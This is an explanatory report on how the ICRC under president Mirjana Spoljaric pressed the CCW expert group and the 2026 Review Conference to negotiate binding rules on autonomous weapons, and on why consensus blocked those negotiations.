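# Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the ICRC and the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons

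## What are the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and what have Spoljaric and the ICRC asked of them?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. According to the May 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, a person activates the weapon, and it strikes when information from its sensors about the surroundings fits a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

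Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, a Swiss diplomat named in most ICRC documents as Mirjana Spoljaric, became president of the ICRC in October 2022. She has pressed governments to negotiate a treaty on these weapons, but they did not agree to start negotiations at their November 2026 conference.

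### The convention and its group of experts

The CCW is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought and, among other things, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. The treaty dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, formally called High Contracting Parties. Its purpose, according to the introduction to a printed edition, the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), is to minimise suffering by prohibiting or regulating weapons that may cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The bans and limits are in separate protocols, and a state is bound only by the protocols it accepts. For example, Protocol II restricts landmines, and Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. A treaty on autonomous weapons would normally be added to the CCW as another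 protocol.

The CCW's membership matters because it includes the states most able to build these weapons. The ICRC (2016) noted that nearly two-thirds of the world's states had joined, including global and regional military powers.

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference (the parties' main conference, normally held every five years) set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to take over the work. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations, and any party may attend.

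The GGE's most recent mandate dates from November 2023, when the parties instructed the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ..." (United Nations, *Final report*, 2023). The closing words left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration with no legal force. This made the mandate acceptable to governments that want no treaty. Reuters journalist Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that these include Russia and the United States, which argue that existing law suffices. The mandate also did not extend to negotiations. The group was to prepare the elements, and the parties would decide later whether to use them.

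The parties gave the group ten days of meetings a year. Its report was due at the Seventh Review Conference, though they asked it to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", which it did not do. The parties held a meeting in 2025 that lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks. There they scheduled two more sessions for 2026, the last from 31 August to 4 September, and set the Review Conference for 16–20 November.

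### What consensus means in practice

The CCW parties decide such matters by consensus rather than by vote, so one government can block what all the others want. The advantage is that the major military powers at least acquiesce in anything adopted, but the rule can also keep out widely supported proposals, as it did in May 2023. The group's Chair at the time, Ambassador Flavio Soares Damico of Brazil, had proposed a draft that described autonomous weapons by their function, much as the ICRC does, and required them to be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. The group's conclusions included neither the description nor the requirement, although the description had wide support and most delegations backed the requirement, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023).

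The consensus rule can also block procedural decisions. At their November 2023 meeting, the parties could not confirm their own rules of procedure because they lacked consensus. Varella (2025), in *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm*, blamed Russia, saying it would not confirm the rules unless non-governmental organisations faced restrictions. Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account's charge of "bad faith" is partisan. The parties' own report does record the lack of agreement.

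### The ICRC's standing

The ICRC assists and protects people caught up in armed conflict, and is neither a state nor an ordinary campaign group. It takes part in talks on weapons because it has a mandate to promote and strengthen IHL. It cites this mandate in its December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*.

The ICRC takes part in the talks as an observer. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) include a separate rule allowing its representatives to "participate as observers in the deliberations" of the conference and its subsidiary bodies, so that the conference can draw on its expertise. Non-governmental organisations have fewer rights, since they may attend public meetings and submit papers but may speak only when invited. Those rules were a draft for an earlier conference, but the parties kept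 the same division in 2023, when their final report listed the ICRC among the participating organisations and not among the High Contracting Parties. The ICRC can therefore speak, circulate papers and suggest wording, but unlike the parties, it cannot approve or block decisions.

The parties can also meet without the ICRC. In 2024 the GGE's next Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held an informal meeting on the draft text for High Contracting Parties only, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained about it. Before the March 2025 session, the Chair consulted the parties informally three times and the observers once, by Varella's count.

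### The requests, from 2021 to the first joint appeal

Spoljaric inherited the substance of the ICRC's position from her predecessor, Peter Maurer. The organisation had urged states since 2015 to agree on international limits, and in May 2021 it recommended new legally binding rules. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* records that Maurer announced the change in a speech to diplomats. The ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricting all others.

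The ICRC explained why it wants law rather than a political declaration, which would be easier to get, in *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement for the GGE's March 2022 session whose heading carries the wrong year. It doubted that principles or political commitments would be precise enough to keep states from developing weapons that others consider illegal, or that they would offer any recourse if a state broke its word. It also answered the objection that there is too little evidence of humanitarian harm to justify new rules by pointing to landmines, which are already triggered by their victims and whose toll on civilians is well documented. CCW parties restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, and a majority of states then banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. The comparison works well for the trigger, since in both cases the user does not know who or what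 will set the weapon off. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a weapon with far better sensors than a mine would do, and on that question the ICRC was arguing more from risk than from a record of casualties.

In July 2022, at the end of that year's sessions, the ICRC's request was still fairly cautious. In *Autonomous weapons* (2022), it urged states to take "immediate, concrete steps" to "pave the way towards treaty negotiations". It regretted that the group's conclusions did not reflect the seriousness of the issue. This was the ICRC's last statement after a GGE session before Spoljaric took office.

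Spoljaric took up the subject in her own name on 26 April 2023 at a conference in Luxembourg, where she called the risks of unconstrained use in armed conflict "stark" (Spoljaric 2023, *ICRC President calls for new, binding international constraints*). Three weeks later the GGE met and concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The ICRC sharply criticised this conclusion in an institutional statement afterwards. It said the conclusion added nothing to existing law, gave no guidance on which weapons fall under the description, and covered only use, which left states free to develop weapons that would be unlawful by design. The ICRC had earlier spoken of paving the way, but it now urged states to "formally launch negotiations".

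On 5 October 2023, Spoljaric and António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, made their first joint appeal, which took the matter from diplomats in Geneva to "world leaders". In *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* (2023), they asked governments to start negotiating a legally binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". They called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross".

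### Two deadlines in one year

Guterres and Spoljaric wanted treaty negotiations finished by 2026, whereas the GGE only had to report to the Review Conference that year. The parties wrote the group's mandate about six weeks after the appeal, but they neither ordered negotiations nor set a date for a treaty. Even if the GGE had agreed on every element a year early, it would have met the parties' requirements without producing a treaty.

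In den Bosch told Le Poidevin in March 2026 that governments would realistically miss the treaty deadline, and that the deadline lay outside the remit of the Geneva talks. The talks could at most produce a non-binding text, which the Review Conference might then use as a reason to open negotiations. But he warned that technology would overtake states if they waited.

### From optimism to urgency

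When the GGE began work under its new mandate in March 2024, the ICRC (2024) told the delegations that it was "optimistic about the momentum" towards binding rules. It had some grounds for optimism, as 164 states had just voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution on autonomous weapons that Austria had introduced with 43 co-sponsors. The ICRC's request to the group was modest and fitted the mandate. It asked the group to build on the 2023 conclusions, spell out which autonomous weapons could never be used lawfully and which other weapons states must prohibit, and work out restrictions for the rest. It called the mandate's timeline "long" and hoped this would not "foster complacency".

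By the summer of 2026 that time had nearly run out, and the ICRC's requests turned to what should happen next. In a June 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC repeated that it wanted to keep the worst kinds of autonomous weapon out of use, not to ban every kind. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the final session, asks the parties to adopt the group's draft report with its set of elements, send it to the Review Conference, and use it there as the basis for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument in 2027.

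The second joint appeal came out on 25 August 2026, six days before that session opened. Guterres and Spoljaric returned to the moral line they had drawn in 2023, and now wrote that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing it. They said the gap between technology and regulation had widened since their first appeal, and that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was well underway. They gave the GGE more credit than the ICRC had in 2022 or 2023, describing its "painstaking work" as the ideal basis for negotiations. They called the coming Review Conference the "clearest path available" to a decision.

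The 2026 appeal used stronger language but asked for less. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric had asked states to finish a treaty within about three years. In 2026 they asked states to begin, and set no new date for finishing. The closest the text comes to a deadline is the sentence "This year must mark a turning point." *Autonomous weapon controls*, UN Geneva's report on the appeal, overstates this when it describes a renewed "deadline-driven push". The second appeal is also less specific about the rules. The first had singled out weapons controlled by machine learning as "an unacceptably dangerous proposition" and listed the kinds of restriction Guterres and Spoljaric wanted. The second asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and left the detail to the ICRC's technical papers.

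The factual claims also grew stronger, though less evenly. In October 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric referred to increasing reports of testing and use. In March 2024 the ICRC told the GGE that several companies claimed their armed drones could strike autonomously, and in some cases already had. It found the claims of use extremely difficult to verify, but judged that "the infrastructure does exist". At the press briefing on the second appeal, Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, said that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield", according to Larson's AFP report *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). Yet on the same day the Associated Press reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use.

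The two reports probably differ over what counts as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition covers any weapon that picks its own target after activation, including one that attacks only tanks or radars, and Gisel clearly meant that broad class. Machines that hunt people without human control are a narrower and more alarming category, and Larson adds that experts knew of no confirmed case of one. The appeal's phrase "dangerously close" fits this narrower meaning.

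Gisel's remarks, like the working paper and the statements to the GGE, express the institution's position. Spoljaric's contributions are fewer and broader: the Luxembourg speech, the two appeals she issued with Guterres, and a statement of 12 November 2026, four days before the Review Conference opened. The ICRC (2026) published that statement under a title urging states to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines". On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC issued an institutional statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), warning in its title that states "must act now" if people are to keep meaningful control over how weapons use force.

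## What did the rolling text say, and what did the ICRC want kept or added?

At the GGE's first session of 2024, governments set out their positions on autonomous weapons. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined these with the group's earlier work in a single draft, and proposed it to the second session that year as a "rolling text". The group worked from this draft until it finished its work in September 2026. A week later, in den Bosch told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that he had held many informal consultations alongside the formal sessions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

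In den Bosch revised the draft repeatedly. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two more, from December 2025 and June 2026. In July 2026 the text became part of the group's draft final report, which he revised on 3 September. Paragraph numbers changed between versions, so a reference to a paragraph needs to include the version.

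### The version of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, opens with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could accept a sentence for two years and still reject it on the last day. The text has five boxes.

Box I characterises a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if it also has non-lethal uses. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. The choice affects which weapons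 the rules cover, because if a weapon has to perform all three functions alone, a government could give a person a nominal part in one of them and claim that the rules do not apply.

Box II affirms that IHL applies fully to the development and use of LAWS and that it binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines.

Box III contains the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. It prohibits the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibits using LAWS against civilians, or in an attack where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". States are to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures.

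For all other LAWS, Box III calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention
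- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to "military objects"

Box IV covers the weapon's life cycle. States should review the weapon's legality, and again after significant modifications. They should test it in realistic simulations, train its operators and guard against bias, including "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Box V concerns accountability, which people cannot transfer to machines, and requires states to investigate incidents that may involve violations of IHL.

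The prohibitions used firm language but added little to the law, since a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already unlawful. Most of the new content was in the measures on human control and testing, where the verb was usually "should".

### What the ICRC wanted to keep

The ICRC wrote its working paper of August 2026 in response to the July draft report, and its paragraph numbers are those of that draft. It considered the draft good enough to start treaty negotiations, provided that governments did not weaken four parts of it:

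- The characterisation of LAWS in paragraph 25, on which all the other provisions depend.
- The prohibitions in paragraphs 31–34, above all the ban in paragraph 32 on use where effects cannot be anticipated and limited.
- The specific measures of human judgement and control in paragraph 36(a)–(d), whose "current level of detail" the ICRC did not want to lose.
- The life-cycle duties in paragraphs 38 and 39. These included testing in realistic and variable environments, and ensuring that the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way.

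The ICRC read the ban in paragraph 32 together with paragraph 39(c), which required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its view, the two provisions put into practice IHL's existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

The ICRC's December 2025 position paper explains the reasoning behind its position. As Sari summarises it, the ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Because an autonomous weapon picks its target after activation, the user must decide this beforehand for every strike the weapon might carry out across its whole area and period of operation. This is realistic only if the weapon behaves predictably and the limits on targets, area and time are strict.

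Sari objects that IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the specific object they are about to hit, and that there is no specific object yet when the weapon is activated. One of his examples is the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile signatures and dives on a match. People decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, but the weapon establishes that a particular emitter is one. Sari argues that no autonomous weapon could be lawful if people had to complete every legal determination before launch, and the ICRC does not take the position that all such weapons are unlawful.

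This is a serious problem for the theory, but less so for the limits the ICRC draws from it. After launch, a weapon that may attack only radars has a fairly narrow technical task, while one that may attack anything the enemy is using would have to make something much closer to a legal judgement.

### The ban on targeting people

The ICRC also proposed two additions. One, a new paragraph 35 bis, would prohibit developing and using LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The wording is close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ban would depend on what triggers the weapon, so a weapon that recognises tanks would fall outside it even though it may kill the crew.

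The best of the ICRC's three reasons concerns IHL, which protects civilians and also fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violating the law. A target profile can describe a uniform or a rifle, but a fighter's protection can depend on what he is doing at that moment, and to a sensor, someone laying down a rifle may look much like someone crouching to reload. This reason does not separate people from objects as cleanly as the ICRC's proposal does, since a tank crew can surrender too. Russia, by contrast, told the preparatory committee that it already saw big advantages in LAWS, which in its view can reduce harm.

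The policing argument is that security forces would probably adopt these weapons once they existed. Human rights law permits force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine reacting to a sensor match is poorly suited to judging whether those conditions are met. However, the CCW deals with armed conflict, and a protocol to it would not normally regulate the police. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to ban developing these weapons than to ban using them in war.

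The ICRC's remaining concern is proliferation. It warns that states, armed groups, criminals and terrorists may acquire, modify or misuse the weapons. A ban on development would reduce the supply of purpose-built systems but do less to limit improvised ones, because armed groups do not join the CCW and a competent programmer might adapt vehicle-recognition software to recognise people.

### The bus

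The other addition, paragraph 36(b) bis, would restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", which are objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. IHL also allows attacks on objects that become military objectives through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries military personnel.

Suppose an army uses a bus to take soldiers to the front. The bus is a military objective while it is used this way, and an enemy commander activates an autonomous weapon with a target profile that fits it. By the time the weapon finds the bus, the soldiers have got off and the bus is back on its ordinary route, full of civilians. Its shape and heat signature are unchanged, so the weapon registers a match and strikes. The sensors worked correctly, but the target profile does not capture the change in the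 bus's legal status. A tank would almost certainly still have been a lawful target.

The restriction would not prevent mistaken identity. As Sari points out, classing mobile rocket launchers as military objectives by nature does not establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. The restriction would also have a military drawback, since armed forces could not use autonomous weapons against civilian lorries carrying ammunition, for instance. The ICRC claims only that the risk to civilian objects would be "significantly lower", and the bus example supports that.

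The ICRC says earlier versions of the rolling text contained this restriction, citing those of May and December 2025. But the December version says "military objects", which is not an established category in IHL. The drafters may have meant the same thing, but the wording was open to dispute.

### The last two days

In den Bosch made some of the cuts himself. His revised draft of 3 September dropped the July draft's paragraph 34, on manufacturing and related matters. He told delegates that some of them would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but that "should" might weaken existing obligations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions would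 jeopardize the whole package.

Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability that day, so the revised draft still contained them. But in den Bosch acknowledged that paragraph 39 used terms that some delegations did not regard as agreed in IHL or as having a shared meaning. Those delegations had a point, because Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland writes that the GGE repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" without agreeing on it, and that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term. His abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

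The terms were deleted the next night. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had pushed for the deletions. The Post cited documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the talks. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, dates the rewriting to the final 15 hours. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese-language summary for the news agency Xinhua, adds that the meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

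The Post's sources were anonymous, but others support the main points. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, also names Russia and the United States. Austria, without naming anyone, told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had brought partly fundamental changes "at last minute". According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Post also reported the removal of a requirement that humans review targets chosen by AI. But the December 2025 text had no such rule for individual targets, and one would seem inconsistent with weapons that by definition select targets without human intervention. The closest passage called for a human to assess the legal obligations, and the Post may have been paraphrasing a later version of it.

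### What the parties adopted

The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, but the non-binding report is officially dated 4 September because the delegates had "stopped the clock" that evening, a diplomatic practice of treating the hours after midnight as part of the previous day. The table compares the report with the ICRC's requests, using the paragraph numbers of the July draft.

| ICRC request | Adopted report |
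|---|---|
| Keep the characterisation (25) | Kept, with changed wording |
| Keep the prohibitions, especially where effects cannot be anticipated and limited (31–34) | Prohibitions remain, but the ICRC and Brazil say the one on unpredictable effects is gone |
| Keep the specific measures of human control (36) | Control and human judgement required; only some of the measures remain |
| Keep the testing and reliability duties (38, 39) | Some risk-reduction measures remain; predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability are gone |
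| Ban systems that target people (35 bis) | Not added |
| Restrict use to military objectives by nature (36(b) bis) | Apparently not added; no delegation reported it |

The June 2026 version of the rolling text referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but these words were later removed. Brazil told the preparatory committee that all previous versions had included them, although the December 2025 version did not. Ireland and Norway also complained about the removal. Ireland regretted the loss of references to legal reviews of modified weapons as well, and Norway the loss of references to human authorisation for material changes to mission and target parameters.

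Delegations described the report's prohibitions very differently. France found "clear prohibitions" and Spain a two-tier structure, but Brazil thought the prohibitions had been diluted and Cuba found no two-tier approach. Human Rights Watch says the report includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. These accounts are consistent if the report keeps prohibitions that restate IHL but omits the more specific one on effects, which the ICRC wanted most. Human Rights Watch also says the report no longer refers to design and development, an omission the ICRC had criticised in the group's 2023 conclusions.

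The phrase on human control also changed. During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The Chair, the United States and the ICRC all describe the result as "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether the control has to be human.

### How the Chair and Turkey read it

The characterisation was the best-preserved part of the rolling text. Sari quotes the adopted paragraph 25 in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The weapons and components no longer need to be functionally integrated, only "operating together", and the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Sari thinks the looser requirement could cover parts of a sensor network that merely might feed data to a weapon. In den Bosch told delegates that the meaning was essentially the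 same.

Before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that he read paragraph 25 as classifying systems by what they can do, not by their primary function or their designers' purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function and had not adopted them. On this reading, a manufacturer could not take a weapon out of the category by describing it as something else.

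He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose the group, the weapon falls outside the characterisation. If they choose only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to strike, the weapon remains a LAWS. Colombia and Ireland later cited this statement as part of the outcome, but it is the Chair's interpretation, and the parties did not adopt it as text.

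At the same meeting, Turkey recorded its understanding that the elements create no legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". Turkey reads "must" in the text as reflecting only the obligations each state already has, and it pointed out that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. It also rejected any reading that would require constant, direct human control. Turkey was right that the report creates no obligations, since it is not binding. The statement matters more as a sign of how Turkey would argue if other governments later cited the report as evidence of what IHL requires.

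### Verdicts on the result

The preparatory committee also heard more favourable assessments. The United States praised the characterisation, which it said the group had long struggled to reach, and the paragraphs explaining control and human judgement. It said the group had not agreed on reviewing modified weapons because it lacked time. Germany had wanted more, but "after a few nights rest" it considered the text an excellent result, given how many ways the process could have failed. In den Bosch called the text "monumental", largely because governments had agreed on all of it by consensus.

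The ICRC welcomed the characterisation, the structure of prohibitions and restrictions, and the statements that control and human judgement must remain in the use of force and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. But it said the report restates general rules of IHL without turning them into operational guidance for those who develop and use the weapons. It called this "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end". The ICRC named bans on anti-personnel and unpredictable autonomous weapons as matters to settle in treaty negotiations. It did not mention military objectives by nature.

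In August the ICRC called the draft's set of elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations but insisted that governments keep its essential parts. In September, after several of those parts had been removed, it used the same phrase for the report together with everything the group, the Chair and states had produced over three years. Negotiators could use that broader basis to return to the provisions removed on the final night.

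## Why did the 2026 Review Conference not open treaty negotiations?

The conference did not open negotiations because Russia refused to accept them and the CCW parties decide by consensus. By the time Russia made its last objection, the governments that wanted a treaty had already given up most of what the ICRC had asked for, hoping to bring Russia and the United States into an agreement.

The ICRC had asked for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument in 2027, based on the GGE's report. In its June paper, the ICRC (2026) specified the form, telling states to use the conference "to launch negotiations on a new Protocol". In their August appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric asked governments to "move beyond incremental discussions" and warned that people would die if they did not act quickly. Spoljaric repeated the call in her statement of 12 November, and the ICRC (2026) published its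 recommendations to the conference the next day.

The GGE had not recommended opening treaty negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told the preparatory committee in September that the group's report only asked the conference to endorse the set of elements and to "decide by consensus" how the group should continue. Supporters of a treaty therefore had five days to obtain a negotiating mandate that the group had been unable to propose.

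### How many states wanted a treaty

Support had been growing. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that a record number of states backed negotiations on binding rules by the end of the September session. In November, most counts came to about 100:

- Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) put the number at around 100, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.
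- Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes a Swissinfo report that gave it as nearly 100.
- The Guardian wrote of more than 100, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report.

These figures are rough and do not all measure the same thing. Reuters counted countries that wanted binding rules within a short time, while Swissinfo counted those that had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban. A government can favour a treaty in principle and still object to a particular mandate or date. The Guardian reported that China and Iran had said they supported or were open to a new protocol, which is a weaker commitment than campaigning for one. In September China had asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus.

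### The competing plans

The plans differed on how long the work should take and whether it should end in a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within one year, according to the Guardian. Magnus Løvold writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that about a dozen states supported it. He favours a treaty and has published the most detailed account of the negotiations.

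The week's talks centred on a proposal for a protocol by 2028. Løvold says a clear majority backed it at first. It would have given negotiators about twice as long as the ICRC had suggested, but it would have committed them from the start to a legally binding result.

The Guardian named South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. France's position, at least, seems more open than that. In September the French delegate said that a new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but that France would work towards whatever could win consensus. France might well agree to negotiate first and settle the legal form later.

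The United States proposed a five-year timeline, according to the Guardian. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed the idea and said states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The cluster munitions treaty did take about 15 months. However, the governments that wrote those two treaties worked outside the CCW and did not need the agreement of Russia or the United States, neither of which joined either treaty. Docherty's examples show that drafting can be quick, but they are less useful for judging how long it takes to persuade a military power that does not want the result.

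### What the opponents objected to

Russia's refusal to negotiate in November was consistent with the position it had set out at the preparatory committee in September. It said then that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control matters for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own methods. It also wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions".

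Russia's claim that autonomous weapons can reduce harm is an argument against a total ban, which the ICRC does not propose. The claim that existing law suffices is harder to answer, because the ICRC agrees that the law applies. The two sides disagree about whether the law is specific enough to guide a commander who uses such a weapon. If each state decides that for itself, their answers will differ. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

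The United States' main argument to the preparatory committee was that the group needed more time, for example to explain how IHL applies to these weapons. It wanted a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. On their own, these arguments support a longer negotiation rather than a non-binding result. But the Guardian reported that the United States was also reluctant to commit to a binding protocol, even though it said that President Trump and President Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that same week.

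India also wanted the group to keep deliberating. It said that states face "different security realities" and that rules should not stigmatise new technologies or impede legitimate research. It suggested that governments use the group to discuss how they were applying the agreed elements at home.

Supporters of a treaty were impatient with further deliberation. Austria said that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the questions still open after the September session, and Switzerland said a "mere rollover" of the old mandate would not match the urgency of the issue. Panama proposed that if the parties adopted a similar mandate, they should cut the group's meetings to five days at most.

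### The dispute over observers

The conference lost time before it reached these questions. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had raised a similar objection in 2023. This time, diplomats told Reuters, Russia's objections forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings.

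Diplomats also told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the American delegates wanted a statement that everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny found no Russian response in the Guardian's report. Russia had promised in September to participate constructively, and the diplomats who accused it of bad faith were anonymous and had just spent a week arguing with it. Still, delay did favour Russia, because starting late leaves less time to overcome opposition at a conference with a fixed closing date.

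The ICRC is also an observer, so the dispute could in principle have affected it, but the reported exclusions concerned countries that are not parties to the convention. Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference chair on the final day in protest at these exclusions. The ICRC was still making its case in public halfway through the week, when it issued its statement of 18 November. It is less clear how much access it had to the closed meetings where governments settled the wording.

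### The last night

Løvold followed the text through its successive versions. The table shows how the central phrase changed.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
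| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. Delegates had also begun to argue over what the new rules would do. A heavily qualified sentence now said that they would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, and that negotiators would develop new rules only "where necessary". This mattered to the ICRC because a ban on weapons that target people would be a new rule for any government that considers such weapons lawful today.

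Friday's "framework protocol" puzzled the delegates. The CCW is already a framework for protocols, and nobody seemed to know how another framework would fit under it.

The pro-treaty majority made the next concessions, trying to win over both Russia and the United States. An instrument with binding and non-binding parts was not an entirely new idea. Switzerland had said in September that it wanted a binding instrument but was open to a combination of the two. A mandate for such an instrument would still have pointed towards a treaty if it included a presumption in favour of a protocol. But the majority then dropped that presumption, and by 2:00 the text no longer specified whether any part of the result would be binding.

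Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Some delegates suspected that Russia was playing a "two-level game", in which a negotiator uses limits set at home to extract concessions abroad.

In his headline, Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally. He describes both as weakening the text during the week, and the majority gave up the protocol to accommodate them. But he mentions only Russia when he describes the final change, from "negotiate" to "elaborate". If Russia had accepted the 2:00 text, the conference could have opened some form of negotiations, though not the treaty negotiations the ICRC wanted.

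### Where the consensus rule comes from

The convention itself does not give every party a veto over the start of negotiations. Under Article 8, any party may propose an additional protocol on a type of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states to consider the proposal. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. The counts of around 100 supporters may include countries outside the convention, and some supporters might not want to force a conference, but 65 was probably within reach.

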